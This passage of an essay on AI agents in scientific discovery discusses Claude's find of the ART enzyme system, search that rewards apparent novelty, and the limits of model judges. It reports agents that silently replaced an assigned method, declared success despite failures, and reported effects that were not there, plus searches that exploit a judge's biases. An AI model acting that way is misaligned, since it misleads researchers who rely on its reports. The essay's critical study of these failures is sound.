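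Only the ten repeats, which all missed, are a fair sample of how often a run succeeds, because nobody would have repeated the original run if it had found nothing. If the chance of success were one in ten, ten misses in a row would happen about 35 percent of the time. If it were one in four, they would happen about 6 percent of the time, so the true chance per run is probably well under a quarter.

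The hard part was looking at the DNA, as looking at the plate may have been for Fleming. A line in the prompt telling agents to print the DNA beside each promising gene would probably have made the discovery routine. Nobody knew beforehand that the line was worth adding, but a general habit of reading raw data would have had the same effect.

The tests also help to grade the recognition. A model that had not been through the search recognised the array as soon as it received the sequence, so the search did not have to change the model's standard. Nobody had written the agent's standard into the prompt, which makes this the best reported example here of the second grade, the unwritten standard. It is a weak example, because a biologist could easily have written "look for regular repeats". Yoon and colleagues trace the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

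### The dispute over ART

Several biologists thought the announcement made too much of a common kind of result. According to MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, one biologist wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Bonnie Berger of MIT said in TecnoAndroid's *Claude scopre un enzima simile a CRISPR* that scientists find interesting sequence patterns fairly often, and that the bottleneck is working out what those patterns do.

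This is a fair criticism of any claim that ART is a breakthrough, but it supports the claim that an agent can recognise what biologists find interesting. If experts often follow up such patterns, the agent picked the sort of thing an expert would pick. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, read the preprint and called the find "genuinely intriguing", according to NDTV Profit's *Claude Uncovers CRISPR Like Previously Unknown Enzyme System Hidden in Bacteriophages*. He said it merits further investigation, which is a judgement of its interest, not its value.

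Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* reports that a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme, and a non-coding region beside it, in a giant virus called MarsHill. Anthropic accepts that the enzyme was known. It claims, in The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein as parts of a wider system.

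Mario Rodríguez Mestre disputes that too. He recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen and says his group had already found the enzyme in 2022. He told CNN that his unpublished work describes "essentially the same finding", and that he had shared drafts of his dissertation with Claude through a private account. He does not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately. He thinks his material may somehow have reached the model in training, or, more plausibly, that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" suggests.

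Anthropic has replied that it did not train the model on user transcripts, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that it used Mestre's work. The ten failed runs are also weak evidence against a leak. A model that had learned about the array from a dissertation might be expected to check for it on reaching the right enzymes. None of the agents did, but agents often fail to use information they have.

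If Mestre's account of his own research is right, people recognised the system first, and Claude's find was new only to the published record. That would matter a great deal for credit, but it would not show that Claude failed to recognise anything, unless Claude was recalling his work.

The question of guidance is harder to settle. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that Yoon used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared the Nobel Prize for CRISPR. The team chose reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes whose neighbouring genes had already led to several remarkable systems. Looking next to these enzymes was also established practice. *Identification and classification of reverse transcriptases in bacterial genomes and metagenomes* (Sharifi and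 Ye, 2021) presents a tool that reports what surrounds each one, as a clue to its function.

People chose where to look and gave the agents a strong hint about what to look at, but the agents decided to read one stretch of DNA and judged that it was odd. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London still calls this a real shift from asking a model to analyse a given dataset, because the agents had to judge for themselves what was interesting.

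Some philosophers would deny that Claude discovered anything, because they think a discoverer needs capacities such as awareness of its own reasoning. Duede and Friedman reject that requirement in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*. This disagreement is about who counts as the discoverer, and a search can keep a valuable finding regardless of who gets the credit.

ART's function was still unknown when Anthropic last updated its announcement, on 28 October 2026, and the team has not shown that the enzyme is active. The agent recognised ART as interesting, but nobody has yet been able to judge its value. It may turn out to be as useful as CRISPR, or it may interest only specialists in viruses.

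### The finds that nobody reports

The 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way* were included because researchers found them surprising enough to tell, so they show that such successes can happen but not how often. One concerns The AI Scientist, a system that wrote hundreds of machine-learning papers in about a week. One of its papers proposed using a measure of compression to study grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Months later, human researchers independently published much the same idea, with better execution. Jeff Clune, who had worked on the system, pointed out the resemblance.

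The match is less impressive than it sounds. If the system wrote 300 papers, each with a 1 percent chance of anticipating a later human paper, the chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The match is no evidence that the system could tell its good idea from the rest. Clune noticed the resemblance only after other people had shown that the idea was valuable.

Selection also hides the opposite failure, in which a machine finds something excellent and no person recognises it. People have already judged every reported case to be valuable, so we cannot learn from these cases whether a machine could value something that people would reject. They are also poor evidence about the third grade, a changed standard, because nobody reports a search whose evaluator now favours results that nobody else wants yet.

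Anthropic could test part of this with its existing records. It could mix the 20 candidates that the agents shortlisted with 20 drawn at random from the other 3,480 or so, then ask biologists to choose those that deserve further work without knowing which group each came from. If they chose 12 from the shortlist and 4 from the random group, chance would produce a gap that large about 2 percent of the time. That result would be much stronger evidence of the agents' judgement than one remarkable find. The random group might also contain another system that the agents had passed over.

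## What happens when a search is rewarded for looking novel

A search that produces thousands of candidates will nearly always find some that its evaluator rates as new, and novelty is one of the easiest ratings to raise. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) had ten language models describe creatures from another planet, then counted how many of ten features, such as the way a creature moves, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. The score does not depend on whether the creature could survive. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna averaged 2.2 with a neutral prompt and 8.8 when the prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth.

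### Why a stronger search can choose worse candidates

Suppose a judge's score for a glue recipe is the recipe's true value plus an error. If true value and error are independent and vary by the same amount, the highest-scoring recipe will usually have a high true value and an error in its favour, and on average half of its score will be error. The figures below assume that both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

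| Search | Winner's score | Winner's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 recipes | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 recipes | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 recipes, ten of which exploit a fault in the judge | 12.2 | 1.1 | 11.1 |

In the second row, the larger search finds a better glue, although the score overstates its quality by more. In the third row, ten of the recipes have a feature that adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the value, such as a residue that jams the gauge. One of those ten wins, and it is no better than the winner of the small search. The small search avoided this problem only because it tried so few recipes. With one such recipe in every 1,000, it had about a 1 percent chance of coming across any.

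A search can exploit a judge's mistakes without ranking a list of candidates. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes the same failure when developers train a model's weights, select among its outputs or repeatedly revise its prompt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that revised a prompt to raise the score a model judge gave to the resulting explanations. The judge favoured certain keywords, so the program rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard paragraph full of them. The score rose, but the paragraph added no meaning.

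Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured the damage from rewarding a search for looking novel, using claims already known to be true or false. Language models proposed claims about two published tables of results from training small neural networks, for instance that one change to a network helps more when another setting is high. The first table allows 1,740 such claims, of which 198 are true.

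Another model then revised the instructions and steps used to produce the claims, trying to raise a model judge's ratings for novelty and quality. After only three rounds of three revisions each, the ratings had risen on both tables for all three models that proposed claims, while the share of true claims had fallen by 46 to 68 percent. One of these models got 79 percent right on the first table when simply asked for ten claims, and a fall in that range would leave between 25 and 43 percent. The evidence comes from one optimisation run, so another could produce a larger or smaller fall, but the share of true claims fell in every comparison.

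### Four ways to look new

A candidate can look new without being a discovery. It may be a trivial variation, noise, old work restated in new words, or an error mistaken for a result.

Trivial variation wastes effort, but few people mistake it for novelty. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) describes a program that writes 4,000 research ideas on a topic and keeps only about 200 after removing near-duplicates. A search that compared ideas as text could count most of the 4,000 as new, just as it could count a glue recipe with one extra gram of hardener as new.

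Noise scores highly when a measure rewards distance from what people have done before. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) used a model judge to score how far agents' solutions to machine-learning competitions differed from people's, on a scale from 0 to 4. As a check, they scored solutions written for a different competition, which averaged 2.39, compared with 1.42 for GPT-5's solutions to the right one. They take this as a sign that GPT-5 was not simply straying from the problem, which is reasonable because nobody had rewarded it for the novelty score. A search rewarded for that score could do best by ignoring the problem, much as uninterpretable images raised the variety scores in the Picbreeder runs.

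Old work described in new words is harder to detect. One proposal in Gupta and Pruthi's study would measure a language model's uncertainty using a "resonance graph". This was the weighted adjacency matrix (a table of how strongly items are connected) from a 2023 paper, and every other step of the proposal also matched that paper. The 2023 paper's authors agreed that the two matched. Expert reviewers in an earlier study had read the proposal without noticing the match, probably because they had been asked to rate its novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

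Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that a document was copied and to search for its source. The experts examined 50 research documents written by language models and judged that 18 of them copied a method outright or borrowed much of it without credit. Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed 12 of these cases, or 24 percent of the 50 documents, and some of the other researchers could not be reached. Their confirmation matters because telling experts to expect copying may have made them too ready to see it. But the experts did not examine human proposals under the same instructions, so the study does not show that models copy more than people do.

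Errors can pass for discoveries when nobody checks how a result came about. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have language models carry out a research project from idea to paper, three of which failed. In one, the agent was to combine a learned model of an environment with a new planning method. The training run reached its time limit with 1 percent of the steps complete, and the agent replaced the planning method with a simpler, standard one. Anyone who trusted the project's description would have credited any good result to a method the agent never ran. Trehan and Chopra also found that agents declared success despite obvious failures. In the LongChang experiments, some agents reported altered laws in a room that had none.

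### Why most flagged candidates can be worthless

Even a fairly accurate judge produces a shortlist of mostly worthless candidates when valuable ones are rare. Suppose a search generates 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are valuable, and the judge passes 90 percent of the valuable ones and 5 percent of the rest. The shortlist then contains 9 valuable candidates and about 500 worthless ones (0.05 × 9,990).

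| Judge | Valuable candidates passed | Worthless candidates passed | Valuable share of the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly passes 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly passes 5% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly passes 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

If one candidate in 1,000 is valuable and a judge wrongly passes 5 percent of the worthless ones, catching every valuable candidate hardly improves the shortlist. Cutting the false-pass rate to 0.1 percent would make about half the shortlist valuable. Rewarding novelty can make the problem worse by moving the search into regions where fewer things work. If only one candidate in 10,000 were valuable, a judge with the 5 percent rate would pass about 500 worthless candidates and at most one valuable one from every 10,000.

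Statistical tests have the same problem. The 500 false hypotheses in the AutoDiscovery example gave about 25 false findings at the 5 percent level. If the search also tests 10 real effects and has an 80 percent chance of detecting each, it will report about 33 findings, of which about 8 are real. A reader who sees only the most striking of the 33 cannot tell how many tests the search ran.

### What happens when people try out novel ideas

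Bhushan and colleagues compared novelty with performance on ten competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model. GPT-5's solutions averaged 1.42 for novelty, nearly twice the 0.74 of people who won gold medals, but only about 21 percent of its runs performed well enough to earn any medal. The comparison favours the people, because Bhushan and colleagues chose only those who had succeeded. Among the people who won medals, novelty was higher for better medals, rising from 0.29 for bronze to 0.74 for gold.

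The agents made 92 attempts that were in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for performance. This count is compatible with novelty and performance being unrelated, so it does not by itself show that novelty did harm. If they were unrelated, about 4 percent of attempts (a fifth of a fifth) would be in both groups. The main runs contained at most 2,400 attempts, so that would be up to 96.

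More worryingly, the agents then kept refining the unusual solution in 80 of the 92 cases, and the median gain from the next attempt was zero. In one run on cassava leaf diseases, GPT-5 reached a highly novel method by its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row, a result that might have led a person to conclude that the method had reached its limit.

In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested research ideas by having people carry them out. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either a human expert or a language model, without telling them which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on experiments and a short paper. Expert reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, then rated the results from 1 to 10. The table compares these ratings with those that other reviewers had given the written ideas.

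| Rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas were ahead on every rating before the experiments and behind on every rating afterwards. The final differences could be due to chance, but the larger falls for AI ideas are statistically significant. Reviewers had often assumed that a method would work. Once the experiments were done, they could see whether it had, and they noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements.

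The fall in the novelty rating is odd, because carrying out an idea cannot make it less new. Stricter reviewers cannot fully explain it, since the human ideas kept their novelty rating. The AI ideas were also selected much more heavily. A program generated thousands of drafts, and a language model ranked the survivors. Some of the fall may therefore be the gap that strong selection always produces. All the ideas were about prompting language models. The AI ones came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so today's models may do better.

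*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested AI research ideas against later publications. A language model wrote 200 ideas from the standpoint of June 2023, and Jiang scored each by the citations and venues of similar papers from the next 30 months. Among the 100 ideas written with access to earlier literature, those that a model judge rated as more novel tended to score lower (correlation −0.29). Among the other 100, the correlation was −0.14 and could be due to chance.

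I would put little weight on the negative sign, because an idea scores well only if it resembles what many researchers went on to do, which works against unusual ideas. The model's training data also ran to December 2023, so some of its apparent predictions may have come from papers in that data. The result is still a reason not to use a judge's novelty rating to forecast influence.

### How well models judge novelty

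A novelty reward would be less dangerous if the judge could at least recognise an unoriginal idea. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. They included only papers whose reviewers largely agreed about novelty, and converted the reviewers' ratings to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Seven models rated a test set of 277 ideas, using a summary of each idea and the titles and abstracts of related papers.

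None of the models correctly identified any of the 15 ideas rated 1. GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 17.2 out of 100, but by my calculation random guessing would score about 18. The score weights the five ratings equally and combines how many of the ideas at each rating a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that rating. GPT-5's ratings were also off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea a 3 would be off by only 0.86.

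The models' reasons were much better than their ratings. The models made most of the reviewers' points about what was old and new, then chose a rating near the middle. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, found the same pattern in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, with a best score of 17.1. They then trained a small program to predict the rating from a model's internal state at the end of its reasoning, instead of using the rating it gave. This beat the best rival method by 22 percent on average, so the internal state holds information that the stated rating leaves out. But the new scores were between 20 and 25, not far above guessing.

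The models may have had a harder task than the reviewers, who had read the full papers. Model judges do better on narrower questions. When Bhushan and colleagues asked GPT-5 how far an attempt differed from the agent's own earlier attempts, its ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with people's. GPT-5 had the complete record in its prompt, along with detailed rules about what counted as a difference.

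### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to test candidates empirically, but this can be expensive. Si and colleagues paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each project, and $50 for each review, which comes to roughly $2,900 an idea before computing costs. At that rate, testing the 509 candidates flagged by the first judge in the base-rate example would cost about $1.5 million, or $160,000 for each valuable one. Testing the 19 flagged by the judge with the 0.1 percent error rate would cost about $55,000, or $6,000 for each valuable one. Accurate screening therefore saves a lot of money even when every candidate that passes is tested.

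Where a computer can check the answer, testing takes much less work and can be part of the reward. Yang and Shi also ran their optimisation with a reward for claims that other models rated unlikely but that proved true when checked against the table. One resulting procedure drafts 30 claims and keeps 10. The share of true claims rose from 79 to 83 percent, and the claims were true more often than other models predicted. Because Yang and Shi had picked this procedure out of 19 evaluations, its gain could have been luck, so they tested it again in fresh runs. The gain held up, but they confirmed it for only one model on one table.

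Replication on unseen data filters out most chance findings. If the search retests all 33 findings from the earlier example on new data, about 6 of the 8 real effects will pass again, but only about 1 of the 25 false ones will. The data have to be new, however. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with people on 80 percent of a small set of cases, but agreement was only 51.9 percent on the full set.

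Replication does not help when the measure is wrong. Yang and Shi at first found that Claude models proposed more surprising truths after seeing the results of cheap experiments. The finding held in three stages of the study, including one on the second table. They then discovered that their measure of surprise was biased, and the gain disappeared when they corrected it.

Searching the literature can expose disguised copying if the search finds the source. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 disguised copies of published papers. When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a copy together with its source, each detected about 89 percent of the copies. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, GPT-4o detected 69 percent and Claude 51 percent. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi submitted. Current models are probably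 better at finding sources. The test contained only copies, so it doesn't show how often a detector would mistake original work for a copy.

Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If two judges each catch 90 percent of valuable candidates and wrongly pass 5 percent of the others, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree leaves about 8 valuable candidates and 25 worthless ones. If they make identical mistakes, the second judge changes nothing, so agreement between judges proves little. The three judges used by Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen agreed closely about the alien creatures, but all of them scored a feature as zero if the description left it out, which favours long descriptions. Ministral 3 14B, a small open model, had the highest average score, but the judges' agreement is no evidence that its creatures were the best ideas.

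Another remedy is a minimal criterion, as in some versions of novelty search. *ExTra* (2026) applies one to training language models by giving an answer a bonus for being different only if it is correct. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes the reverse, in which novelty is the requirement and measured performance is the goal. An automated researcher looked for ways to make a language model less sycophantic and less inclined to seek power. It could test a proposal only if a model judge with web search rated it surprising enough. The judge rated the best methods from this search as more novel than those from an unfiltered search, and they did better on sycophancy and equally well on power seeking. Requiring novelty can therefore be harmless, or even useful, when the best methods are chosen by another measure.

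Weighted sums offer weaker protection. Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *The Alien Space of Science*, look for combinations of research concepts that fit together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. They rank each combination by this score:

score = (1 − b) × coherence + b × unavailability

With *b* at 0.7, as in the experiments, a sensible and unusual combination with 1 for both coherence and unavailability scores 1.0. An incoherent combination with −3 for coherence and 2 for unavailability scores 0.5, so it ranks lower. But if its unavailability were 4, it would score 1.9 and rank higher, whereas a strict requirement for coherence would have excluded it.

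Using only work from before 2025, the method still found combinations that appeared in 2025 papers at 35.9 times the chance rate. For strictly new combinations the figure was 3.24 times, so the method was much better at anticipating familiar kinds of work. Appearing in a paper also doesn't show that a combination was valuable.

People usually make the final selection. Trehan and Chopra began with more than 135 papers, narrowed the resulting ideas to four, and consulted the original papers' authors before choosing. In Si and colleagues' study, a review took an average of 52.5 minutes. At that rate, reviewing all 509 flagged candidates once would take about 445 hours. People are also easily misled when the question is too general. Reviewers asked about novelty missed the copied uncertainty method, while an expert told to look for a source found it.

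### What strict filters throw away

Each of these remedies can also remove a valuable candidate. If the search with 500 false effects and 10 real ones lowers its threshold from 5 percent to 0.01 percent, it will produce only 0.05 false findings on average. But its chance of detecting each real effect falls from 80 percent to about 14 percent, so it will find one or two of the 10 instead of eight. Replication would have kept about six but required more data.

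Model judges can also pass over good ideas. Jiang calls 23 of the 100 ideas written with access to literature "hidden gems" because they scored well on later impact but below the median with the judge. These tended to be specific technical proposals, which the judge may have rated low for being too modest. However, 40 of the 100 ideas scored well on impact and 57 had low ratings, so chance alone would put about 23 in both groups. High-impact ideas were about as likely as the others to get low ratings, so the ratings did not help to find them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence of a different bias, that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and give less weight to novelty than expert reviews do.

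Checking ideas against real outcomes can also reject valuable ones if the check ends too soon. Jiang acknowledges that matching ideas to published papers may undervalue those that open a new direction. A thirty-month test would have scored Spencer Silver's adhesive at zero, because Arthur Fry first used it on a bookmark five years after Silver made it.

A random sample of the rejected candidates can reveal a systematic fault, such as a judge that rejects every weak glue, but it is unlikely to recover a rare find. In the base-rate example, the first judge rejects 9,491 candidates, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 percent chance of including the only valuable one. The laboratory can cheaply keep the measurements of all 9,491 and still be strict about which findings it announces or pays to develop.
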